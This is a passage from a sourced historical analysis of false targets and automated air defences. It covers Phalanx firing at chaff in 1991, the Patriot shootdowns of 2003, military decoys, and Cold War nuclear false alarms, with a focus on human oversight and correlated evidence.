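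Crews could have rationed their radars in the same way, with one transmitting for several batteries while the others stayed silent. A jammer or a single anti-radiation missile could then have blinded the whole group for a while, but the Israelis would have had fewer transmissions to follow. Rationing requires good communications between batteries and strict discipline in each crew, and Clary found the Syrians poor at deciding what to fire at and when.

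### The burst that hit USS Missouri

Chaff consists of thin metal-coated strips. Each strip reflects a radar best when it is about half a wavelength long, or 1.5 cm for a radar with a 3 cm wavelength. A cloud of thousands of strips can return a stronger echo than a ship, and a missile that steers towards the strongest echo may then follow the cloud.

The Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, part of an inquiry into soldiers' exposure to depleted uranium, gives the official US account. On 25 February 1991, three American warships and the British destroyer HMS Gloucester were shelling Faylaka, an Iraqi-held island off Kuwait. Iraq fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile from the shore, and Gloucester shot it down. During the engagement, Missouri released one or more bundles of chaff. Jarrett was two to three miles off the battleship's port side with its Phalanx gun in automatic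 mode. The department says the gun malfunctioned "for some reason" and fired a short burst at the chaff.

Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four 20 mm rounds struck the ship. They had lost most of their energy by then, and all bounced off except one, which pierced a thin metal wall and passed through a guest cabin. The department records no casualties. Military Wiki's *USS Jarrett (FFG-33)*, a much weaker source, mentions a sailor with a minor neck injury and notes that some people doubt the chaff explanation.

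TWZ's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, an article on a military news site, gives a different sequence of events, with two alarms that day. The real attack came before dawn, when Iraq fired two Silkworm missiles. One soon fell into the sea, and Gloucester shot down the other. Missouri's crew had switched its four Phalanx guns to automatic mode, but none fired, and the missile never came within range of Jarrett's Phalanx.

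By the afternoon Gloucester had left. Iraqi troops ashore blew up an oil well, and the crew of another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, saw the smoke and warned the other ships that a missile was probably coming. Missouri released chaff, which fell between the two American ships. Jarrett's gun locked on to the chaff and fired.

If TWZ is right, the only Phalanx gun to fire that day did so when there was no missile. One ship's crew misread some smoke, and their mistaken warning spread through the group. Another ship then released a decoy, and a third ship's gun fired at it. Anyone on Jarrett who heard the warning and then saw a new echo might have taken them for two independent signs of an attack, although both resulted from the same smoke. The official account includes only one alarm, but it comes from an inquiry mainly about ammunition and may have merged two alarms into one.

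### What the gun checks before it fires

Phalanx can check the three criteria that SIPRI lists for it (approach, predicted path and speed) using only a few radar readings taken within a fraction of a second. An object is on a collision course if its bearing (its compass direction from the ship) stays the same while its distance shrinks.

Chaff should fail the speed test because the strips are so light that they slow down almost at once and drift with the wind. If a wind of 10 metres per second blows the cloud towards a ship sailing towards it at 15 metres per second, the two close at 25 metres per second, less than a tenth of a missile's speed. This fits the Department of Defense's view that the gun malfunctioned.

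The gun may instead have worked as designed on misleading readings. A chaff cloud spreads quickly after it bursts, and its strongest echo can jump from one part of the cloud to another. A jump of 50 metres towards the ship in a quarter of a second looks like an object moving at 200 metres per second. This explanation is speculative, because averaging several readings would normally smooth out such jumps. If the gun was broken, it might have fired at almost anything, so the incident would be poor evidence of how a working gun responds to a decoy.

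Either way, these three tests would not have protected Missouri, because they do not check whether other ships have also detected the object or what lies behind it. Rounds that miss or pass through a cloud of strips keep flying and can hit whatever is behind the target.

### What holding fire would have risked at sea

Jarrett's captain could have required a person to approve each burst. The Los Angeles Times' *Shielding U.S. Warships*, a wartime guide to a ship's layers of defence, lists Phalanx as the last layer, with a range of one mile. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers that mile in about five seconds. In that time an officer would have had to notice the target, rule out chaff and give the order, and still leave the gun time to hit. A crew that takes Phalanx out of automatic mode therefore loses most of the gun's value against a missile.

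The gun could protect only Jarrett, since Missouri was well beyond its effective range. Holding fire would have put Jarrett at risk without making Missouri any more vulnerable to missiles. In hindsight the risk was small, because the only missile that came near the ships was heading for Missouri. Jarrett's crew could not have counted on that, and a missile that chaff diverts from its first target may home in on another ship.

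Banning chaff would have been a worse trade-off. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*, chaff and flares confused the real missile, which crossed close behind the battleship before Gloucester shot it down. Missouri's crew could have warned Jarrett before releasing chaff, but a radio call would have taken up much of the time available. The Los Angeles Times guide describes ships using chaff when a missile is less than two miles away, about 11 seconds before impact.

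The simplest precaution would have been to stop the gun from firing in Missouri's direction. The battleship was about 270 metres long, so at two to three miles it took up at most three to five degrees of Jarrett's horizon. A blocked sector of ten degrees would have covered it with some margin and let the gun fire just as fast in more than 97% of directions. The crew would have had to move the sector as the ships moved, and the gun could not have fired at a missile arriving through it.

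### Drones, false signals and the check that follows

Modern armies have more sensors than the Syrians had in 1982, and deception planners now try to fool several at once. Colonel Josh Glonek's American brigade did this in an exercise in Germany in early 2025, described in TWZ's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery* (2025). The brigade hid its real artillery and set up inflatable guns elsewhere, next to transmitters emitting the kind of signal the opposing side was searching for. Three times, the opponents picked up the signals, sent a drone or a scout to confirm that guns were there, and fired. The brigade had radars waiting to detect the shells, and it used simulated return fire to "destroy" the guns that had fired them.

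As in the Bekaa Valley, the decoys made the other side reveal itself by shooting. In Germany, however, the opponents checked a radio signal against a visual sighting instead of relying on a single sensor. That is normally sound practice, but the same unit had staged both, so the two channels were not independent.

Under military doctrine, planners should prepare for such checks. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) draws on research visits to Ukraine and the manuals of several armies. Under NATO's principles, a deception should be "verifiable by their collection assets in the time required", meaning that the enemy must be able to check the false evidence and find it convincing while there is still time to act. Under American doctrine, planners should likewise allow for the time the enemy needs to collect information, analyse it and decide. NATO also advises reinforcing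 what an enemy already believes, since that is easier than changing it. The Israeli decoys did this by simulating a raid when the Syrians had good reason to expect one.

Ryan and Singer distinguish deceptions that leave an enemy unsure what is true from those that make the enemy confident of something false. A defence that fires only on strong evidence is vulnerable to both, because doubt may keep it from firing at a real attacker and false confidence may make it fire at a decoy. In December 2024, before an attack near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines that played recorded voices to make it seem that soldiers were there. Armed ground robots and drones then captured a Russian trench without any Ukrainian soldier crossing the front line. Russia sends decoy drones at Ukraine's air defences.

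*Army Authorities Expect New Tools To Help Advance TiC 2.0*, published by the military communications association AFCEA, describes a US Army transmitter that costs about $100 and imitates the signals of a unit that is not there. In one exercise, false signals hid a command post so well that the opponents spent 40% of their resources or ammunition on a medical post instead. The command post survived, but in a real war such a deception could direct fire at the wounded.

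The U.S. Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026), published in October, set out the service's new approach to large campaigns. It argues that constant observation makes surprise harder and leaves less time for decisions, so American forces must "sense, decide, move, and strike faster". In the same month, Trevithick (2026) reported in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army To Deceive* that deception was becoming one of the main tasks of uncrewed vehicles in the Army's plans. Speed and deception conflict once both sides adopt them, because more decoys make any one target more likely to be false, and an army trying to decide faster has less time to check.

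American air defences have been slower to use decoys. *False Targets, Real Survivability*, from the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point, says they rely mainly on moving between positions, which the Syrians neglected to do. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported the institute's finding that decoys and related techniques had helped Ukrainian Patriot units survive for more than three years, and that Iranian attacks had recently destroyed expensive American radars in the Middle East.

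The Modern War Institute also describes Russian military bloggers re-examining a video of what looked like a destroyed Patriot system. They noticed a generator of the wrong type, interceptors that seemed to be made of wood, and a crew member calmly driving a tow truck towards the wreck. The longer look exposed the decoy because the bloggers examined details that its builders had not matched. By then Russia had used its weapon, and a real Patriot had shot down a ballistic missile in the same area.

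## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing all three people on board. Between the two shootdowns, an American fighter fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to it. All three incidents were accidents, and none involved enemy deception. In both shootdowns, however, the display showed an incoming missile where there was only a friendly aircraft, which is the error an opponent would try to cause by spoofing.

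Patriot's task in the war was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, it had no role against aircraft, but its crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. About 12 hours before the first shootdown, a battery fired automatically at a track that matched no real object. According to a log quoted in *"HUNDREDS" OF PATRIOT FALSE ALARMS* (2004), the missile left before the crew could override the system.

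### A Tornado that fitted the rule for a missile

Early on 23 March, local time, a Patriot missile destroyed the Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710 at about 18,000 feet. The aircraft was the second of two Tornados returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait and had just begun its descent. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight towards it. The crew sent an IFF interrogation, received no reply and fired in self-defence, as its rules allowed.

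The computer recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a jet descending towards an airfield met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Aircraft usually launch such missiles, and US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said that no Iraqi aircraft took off during the war (UPI, 2003). The crew could not have known that on the third day, but the criteria took no account of how rare these missiles were likely to be in Iraq.

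The aircraft's broken transponder gave no IFF reply, which contributed to the computer's false classification. The crew's IFF interrogation relied on the same transponder, so the missing reply only seemed to be independent confirmation.

Coalition aircraft used two IFF modes, the unencrypted Mode 1 and the encrypted Mode 4. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. Ground crew had tested the aircraft's Mode 4 before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. Even so, the inquiry found no firm evidence that ZG710 answered any interrogation during its mission. The most likely cause was a power failure of a kind that might not trigger a cockpit warning. The crew had procedures for flying with a failed IFF, but could use them only if they knew about the failure. The inquiry thought the missing Mode 1 codes had made the accident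 more likely, although a power failure could have disabled that mode too.

The battery was also cut off from other sensors. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The inquiry judged that with a fuller picture of the airspace, the crew would probably have recognised the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The Cove, an Australian Army website, adds that the other Tornado's IFF was working, so knowing that the two were flying as a pair would have been a strong clue. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis, similarly concludes that the battery relied on Mode 4 alone for identification, and that Mode 4 failed.

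Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The British inquiry gives about one minute. Hawley (2007) gives less than 10 seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its operators. The Cove counts three minutes from the classification to the aircraft's destruction, which would include the interrogation and the interceptor's flight. The British figure is probably the best, because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries, while Hawley mentions his figure only in passing.

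If the crew did have a minute, waiting could have saved the aircraft. According to the inquiry, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A longer look at the same radar would have helped because the Tornado, unlike a well-made decoy, resembled a missile only temporarily.

The Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry considered this crew fully trained, but on generic threats and with little practice in recognising false alarms. A British newspaper report archived in the AI Incident Database called the crew inexperienced. Central Command's own investigation attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

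Stricter general orders might not have prevented the shot. Patriot crews work under one of three settings. "Weapons free" lets them fire at anything not positively identified as friendly, "weapons tight" only at targets positively identified as hostile, and "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a specific order. Sources disagree about whether batteries were on "free" or "tight" that week, but even "hold" would have allowed a crew to shoot at what it believed was an incoming missile.

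### The F-16 that fired first

On 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, the kind of weapon that the Tornado had resembled. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody, AP reported.

The Defense Science Board says the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile system. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, gave the same explanation in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* and thought the pilot had done the right thing. The radar signal was genuine, and the only mistake was about whose radar it was. Other pilots had broken such radar locks without shooting. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes a history of the air war in which pilots released chaff, manoeuvred hard and radioed control aircraft to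 make the battery drop its lock.

UPI cites a Washington Post report that the battery's crew had taken cover from artillery and left the Patriot system in automatic mode. If that is correct, nobody was at the controls to stop a launch.

### Launchers on standby

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look at each target before a missile was fired. John Hawley writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that they had units keep the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The radar could still track a missile and the computer could still select it as a target, but no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had studied Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's later work on its operators' vigilance.

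| Patriot's mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launches only if a person approves |
| Automatic | No launch | Launches unless a person stops it |

The weakness was that the control for making a launcher ready, which is only a preparatory step in semi-automatic mode, also releases the missile in automatic mode if a target is already selected.

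On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier from a mission near Karbala. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) reconstructs what happened on the ground that night, relying on unnamed Army sources. Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter, had been embedded with the Patriot battalion. One battery's display showed a ballistic missile, launched from inside Iraq, heading for the battery itself. The symbol meant that several batteries were tracking the missile, and the battalion's command centre had the same track. The track looked more credible than the false ones the crews had seen before.

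At the command centre, the tactical director, who ran the battalion's air battle, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director wanted only to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the director either did not know this or forgot what it meant. The system fired as soon as a launcher became ready. White radioed that he could see two missiles, and he was killed six seconds later.

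Central Command's summary of its investigation, quoted in NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, confirms that the command centre ordered the battery to launch status and that two interceptors then launched. It also says that soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining that status, but does not explain how.

The crew could have pressed a tab to display more data on the track, including whether it was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone did. About 100 miles to the south, another battery's crew saw the label for the F/A-18 flying with White's jet change from "unknown" to "ballistic missile". That battery was farther back and had more time. Its officers had orders to launch, but they examined the flight data first and held fire. This suggests that a second look would have worked if the standby arrangement had provided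 one.

Commanders could have kept human control over launches more directly by switching to semi-automatic mode and leaving the launchers ready. Hawley's account suggests that they stayed in automatic mode because engaging a ballistic missile requires too many calculations in too little time for the limited computer support in semi-automatic mode. Putting the launchers on standby seemed to preserve the automatic calculations while leaving the launch decision to a person.

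Hawley and Central Command disagree about what the battery fired at. Hawley says the track was entirely false, and that the interceptor flew to where the ballistic missile should have been and picked up the F/A-18 instead. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer Patriot missile that switches on its own radar near the target and destroys it by collision. Central Command's summary says that operators mistook the aircraft itself for a missile. If Hawley is right, even an entirely false track can lead to deaths, because the interceptor's own radar may pick up a friendly aircraft nearby.

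The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that two batteries and the command centre all mistakenly identified a missile, which left the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". But the batteries used the same type of radar and the same classification methods, so their reports were not independent confirmation.

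An Army board recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for not destroying the interceptors in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crew believed they were shooting at a ballistic missile and had done what the Army had taught them. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Where the false tracks came from

Crews saw false tracks hundreds of times before and during the invasion, some on friendly aircraft and others where there was nothing. Before the war, Riggs watched soldiers in a command post in Kuwait prepare for an incoming missile until an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

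Hawley writes that the false track on 2 April was later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar, but does not name its source. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* says that Patriots had already fired at phantom targets in the 1991 Gulf War, and that an Army official later blamed electronic noise from other American systems.

Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and longstanding critic of Patriot, suggests a more specific explanation in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*. When two Patriot radars in the same operating mode illuminate the same aircraft, one could receive the echo of the other's pulse. If that echo arrives 0.1 milliseconds after its own echo, the computer places a second object 15 km behind the aircraft.

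The false object lies on the same line of sight as the aircraft but farther away, so it appears higher and faster. If the aircraft is 15 km from the radar at a height of 9 km, a false echo 15 km behind it appears at a height of about 18 km and has twice the aircraft's sideways speed. Postol's drawings show that, for some heights and distances between radars, the apparent height, speed and rate of descent closely match those of a ballistic missile.

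This is conjecture, as Postol acknowledges in his title. It is consistent with two of Riggs's observations: soldiers said they had never seen such tracks before operating in Kuwait, where many batteries were close together, and the track on 2 April appeared on several radars. But ordinary misclassification could also explain why several radars showed the same track, and engineers can make two radars less likely to interfere with each other by varying their frequencies or the timing of their pulses. Postol's idea is also compatible with Hawley's, since pulses from a neighbouring radar are a form of electromagnetic interference.

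John Pike of the think tank GlobalSecurity.org suggested to Riggs that the fault lay in how computers combined the data. If every radar reported a separate track for the same aircraft, the software might not recognise that the tracks belonged to one object. Pike's explanation is also conjecture. None of the battalion's data recorders was working on 2 April, and Raytheon's trainer had been unable to reproduce the false tracks for training. The Defense Science Board said there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the three incidents.

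An opponent could deliberately produce the effect that Postol hypothesizes. He compares it to a repeater jammer, which spoofs a radar by sending back its pulses. If his hypothesis is right, adding a second Patriot radar to check the first could also create a false track and then seem to confirm it.

Better communication would have helped even without a technical explanation. The U.S. Army's internal paper *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003) says that units in Jordan, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait did not tell each other about the anomalies they had seen, and that soldiers knew little about how the data they entered when setting up Patriot affected the air battle. According to White's father, no one warned pilots that Patriot displays were showing friendly aircraft as missiles.

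### Two aircraft in eleven engagements

Hawley's 2007 review gives Patriot's fratricide rate as 18%, or two of the 11 engagements by American units that he counts. Those two were against the Tornado and the F/A-18, and the other nine were against ballistic missiles. The figure does not mean that Patriot shot at 18% of the friendly aircraft it detected.

*PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) cites a different count, from the television programme *60 Minutes*, in which Patriot attacked friendly targets in three of its 12 uses. The third target was presumably the F-16, which Patriot tracked but never fired at. Neither this total nor Hawley's appears to include the automatic shot at an empty track. Adding that shot to Hawley's 11 engagements makes three mistaken engagements out of 12, or 25%, although only two hit anyone. With so few engagements, one accident more or less changes the percentage a lot.

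The rate is much lower when measured against friendly traffic. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition sorties, or individual flights, and nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days, which it rounded to a friendly-to-enemy ratio of 4,000 to 1. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,500 flights.

With about 60 fire units deployed, the same flight could also appear on several radars. If every unit had seen every flight once, there would have been about 2.5 million sightings. The true number is unknown, but the board thought it was in the millions, which means that even a very unlikely failure could be expected to happen. (The board counted up to 40 American and 22 allied fire units, while the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* lists 41 and 13 batteries.)

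Patriot could have shot down only one friendly flight in about 450,000 if mistaken shots were to make up no more than 1% of its engagements, given the same traffic and the same nine missiles. That rate is 22 times better than its actual record. Fewer friendly flights near the batteries would have had the same effect as a better classifier, so the board recommended safe return corridors for aircraft as well as repairs to IFF.

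The board said that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" and that exercises had shown the problem many times before. It was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. UPI describes one such exercise, Green Flag in 1988, which simulated deliberate jamming of IFF and radio. When friendly fighters strayed into zones reserved for missiles, Patriot crews "fired" at them 50% of the time, compared with 6% when IFF was working. The exercise shows how an enemy could use jamming to make IFF failures like the Tornado's accidental one common, without creating any false tracks.

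### The argument over automatic mode

According to Hawley, Patriot's designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, a commander might accept almost any risk of a mistaken shot to stop a warhead. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where mistakes are more likely. Yet its automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing and gives the crew few chances to influence an engagement.

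When Patriot entered service in the 1980s, the Army advised against using automatic mode. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 changed opinion. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 on the dangers of relying on automation, but largely failed to persuade the Army. After the 2003 shootdowns, a senior member of the investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

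Hawley's main objection concerns the system's operators, who watch a screen for long periods while nothing happens and then have seconds to understand a confusing situation. An Army general described this to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the crews' training did not cover this. The Army also moved people out of operator jobs before they became expert. Hawley concludes that a badly trained crew makes a supervised system fully automatic in practice, because nobody at the controls can recognise when to intervene.

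The case for automatic mode rests on the speed of ballistic missiles. Bertuccelli also gives a flight time of three to four minutes for an Al Samoud, but detecting the launch and passing on the warning take up part of that time. An Army briefing that Postol reproduces gives the actual warning time as 30 to 45 seconds. A Pentagon official told UPI that ballistic missiles arrive with "virtually no warning" and leave no time for human involvement.

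Patriot also did its main job, engaging all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended. None caused damage or casualties. The Army counts all nine engagements as successes, while the Defense Science Board counts eight successes and one probable success. Central Command told Arms Control Today that Patriot units did not engage six other Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*). The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* notes that the Army's own history did not fully explain why Patriot units did not engage several missiles.

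Those results show that Patriot worked against these missiles, but not that it needed to be in automatic mode, because nobody tried semi-automatic mode against the same attacks. Nine engagements in 30 days is far from the mass attack for which automatic mode is most useful. The Defense Science Board similarly said that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a war with few missiles and a great many friendly aircraft. Hawley accepts that a large salvo could overwhelm people who had to approve each shot.

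A fixed delay before firing might work against aircraft. UPI describes a simulation from the mid-1990s in which friendly aircraft strayed from their expected paths for 30 to 79 seconds, and hostile ones for at least 90. Waiting 60 seconds after acquiring a target reduced the likelihood of fratricide by 86% and let no additional hostile aircraft through. This result depends on hostile aircraft straying for longer than friendly ones. An enemy who knew about the delay could fly along a friendly route for as long as possible, like the drone that reached the base in Jordan in January 2024.

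The same delay would be dangerous against ballistic missiles. Bertuccelli estimates that a Patriot response takes 50 to 100 seconds. The delay would raise that to 110 to 160 seconds, and the interceptor would then still have to reach a missile whose entire flight might last only 180 seconds.

One compromise is to use automatic mode for ballistic missiles and a slower procedure for everything else, but this protects aircraft only if the system classifies targets correctly. The Pentagon official said that operators could set Patriot to exclude aircraft, because a falling warhead looks entirely different from a jet. That setting might have saved the Tornado if it had also excluded anti-radiation missiles. It would not have saved White, because the computer had already labelled his aircraft, or a false echo near it, as a ballistic missile.

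### Patriot after 2003

After White's death, the Air Force, which has operational control over Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says there is often too little time to get permission during a ballistic missile attack, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of use. No more missiles came, so the coalition did not need the protection it had lost. In 2017 Hawley reported that the Air Force still had the authority to approve any Patriot shot.

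Crews had also become more cautious on their own. The day after the shootdown, officers at the battery that had fired at White saw 15 ballistic missiles on their display at once. They had lost contact with the command centre and were free to shoot, but they no longer trusted the system and held fire. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft. The officers' distrust prevented more mistakes, but it could have been fatal if even one of the tracks had been a real missile.

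The British inquiry recommended further research into IFF faults. The head of the RAF's Strike Command also wanted each aircraft to exchange a test interrogation with a controller after take-off and to have cockpit warnings for every kind of IFF failure. The newer IFF Mode 5 was then in development. The US Army added satellite radio links between battalion command posts and higher headquarters, and changed the software that identifies objects and matches tracks from different sensors. It also revised training to include incidents like those of 2003 and taught operators to question the computer's classifications.

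A 2006 trial tested new Patriot software and a fire coordination centre, a larger command post meant to take firing decisions away from two people in a battery's van. Hawley took part in the evaluation and found that simulated fratricides, lost network connections and badly matched tracks were still far too frequent. He thought the test unit's poor preparation had made the new equipment hard to judge. A decade later he wrote that similar mistakes still occurred in software tests, especially when events departed from the script, and that the Army had not substantially lengthened its training.

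In June 2025, Patriot crews at Al Udeid air base in Qatar faced a much larger attack than any in 2003. TWZ called their response to Iran's ballistic missiles the largest Patriot salvo in US military history. Two batteries with about 44 American soldiers had stayed to defend the base alongside Qatari forces. A Qatari general quoted by Janes said that Iran fired 19 missiles and the defenders intercepted 18. Satellite images showed that aircraft had left the base beforehand, so the attack tested Patriot's speed severely but its ability to recognise friendly aircraft much less.

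TWZ's *Retired Patriot Battalion Commander On The Challenges Of Defeating Iran’s Barrages* (2026) describes how the system worked by the following March, after four weeks of Iranian missile and drone attacks across the Middle East. David Shank, a retired colonel, said a person orders a lower-level unit to engage a particular target. Batteries also share radar data, and one can use another's radar if its own fails. A battery on such a network is less isolated than the one that shot down the Tornado, but an error in a shared track can reach more launchers. Requiring a human order is not a complete safeguard either, because an officer gave one on 2 April 2003 without intending to fire.

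## False alarms in nuclear warning systems, 1979 to 1983

The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 were all accidents and involved no enemy deception. Cold War officers watching for a nuclear attack had up to half an hour to judge a warning, compared with a few minutes at most for Patriot crews. The Patriot crews' mistakes killed three people, but a mistake by these officers could have started a nuclear war. In each of the false alarms, other evidence contradicted the warning before anyone launched a nuclear weapon.

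### Exercise data on the live screens, November 1979

NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, collected satellite and radar data in a bunker under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. It passed warnings to the Pentagon's command centre, a backup centre in Maryland and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. On 9 November 1979, a test scenario of a Soviet attack got into the live system and appeared at the command posts as a real attack. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, the screens showed 1,400 missiles.

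A land-based missile would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, but the display also showed more than 200 missiles from submarines, which could have arrived much sooner. Defence Secretary Harold Brown described the response in a memo to President Jimmy Carter, filed with a White House cover note, *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that something was wrong. The satellites were working normally but showed no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine missiles. Participants in a conference call judged the alarm false less than six minutes after it began. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, from when the test data appeared until NORAD was confident that there was no attack.

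Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, but *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs and preparing to launch. Brown's account is probably the better one. He had an interest in reassuring the president, but he wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the people involved.

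Nobody established exactly how the test data got through. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests but did not get the money. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by Congress's auditors, records that NORAD later built a test centre away from the mountain.

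### Twos in place of zeros, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In 1980 a faulty 46-cent circuit began replacing some of the zeros with twos. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the report of an investigation by two senators, traces the false alerts that followed.

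At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Such missiles might have left only a few minutes to act. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. After six minutes, its display showed 2,020 land-based missiles. After 12 minutes, the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine missiles, and later 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already hit. All these numbers contain only the digits 2 and 0.

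The screens that showed the computer's totals also showed that the sensors had detected nothing. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, the duty officers therefore knew from the beginning that the alarm was probably false. Hart and Goldwater mention two more clues: the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different numbers.

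The June 1980 alert continued long after officers first doubted the warning. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the night from declassified records. NORAD reported "all clear" three minutes after the first false display, called the information false after 15 minutes and issued its formal "no" after 29. Five minutes before the formal "no", the Pentagon's duty officer had called a Threat Assessment Conference, which brings in senior commanders. The call set off a standard procedure, and Pacific Command sent up its airborne command post. SAC stood down after 33 minutes. Hart and Goldwater say the officer called the conference to close the incident and make clear to everyone that there was no threat. Podvig finds that explanation too generous and sees no good reason why the officers did not end the alert much earlier.

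NORAD's screens received their data by another route and never showed the false missiles, so its staff could not see what had alarmed the others. To find the fault, they ran the system again in the same configuration, and on 6 June the false missiles reappeared. NORAD formally rejected this alarm after three and a half minutes. SAC had already started its bombers' engines again, and took 17 minutes to end its alert.

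NORAD then removed the missile counts from the line-check message. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, but now had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' own data first in most circumstances. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also told commands not to raise their readiness in response to computer-generated warnings unless direct sensor data confirmed them. Brown told Carter that he did not want repeated false alarms to make people ignore a real one.

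### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

Ground radars could give Soviet leaders up to 15 minutes' warning of an American attack. In 1983 the Soviet Union brought early-warning satellites into service to extend this to about 30 minutes. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, an alarm sounded in the bunker south of Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of checking the satellites' warnings. The system reported one missile launch in the United States, then four more.

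The satellite, Cosmos 1382, viewed the American missile fields from a very shallow angle so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. Its designers probably also chose infrared wavelengths that the atmosphere absorbs, to suppress reflected sunlight. At such wavelengths, the atmosphere also hides a missile until it has climbed at least 10 km, and in some cases 30 to 40 km. Forden and colleagues estimate that the designers gave up detecting missiles during about the first minute of flight in order to reduce false alarms.

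It was not enough that night. Forden and colleagues think that the sun, the satellite and high clouds over a missile base in Montana lined up so that the clouds reflected sunlight towards the satellite. As one cloud after another reflected the light, the computer counted new launches. The five reports looked like separate pieces of evidence but had a single cause.

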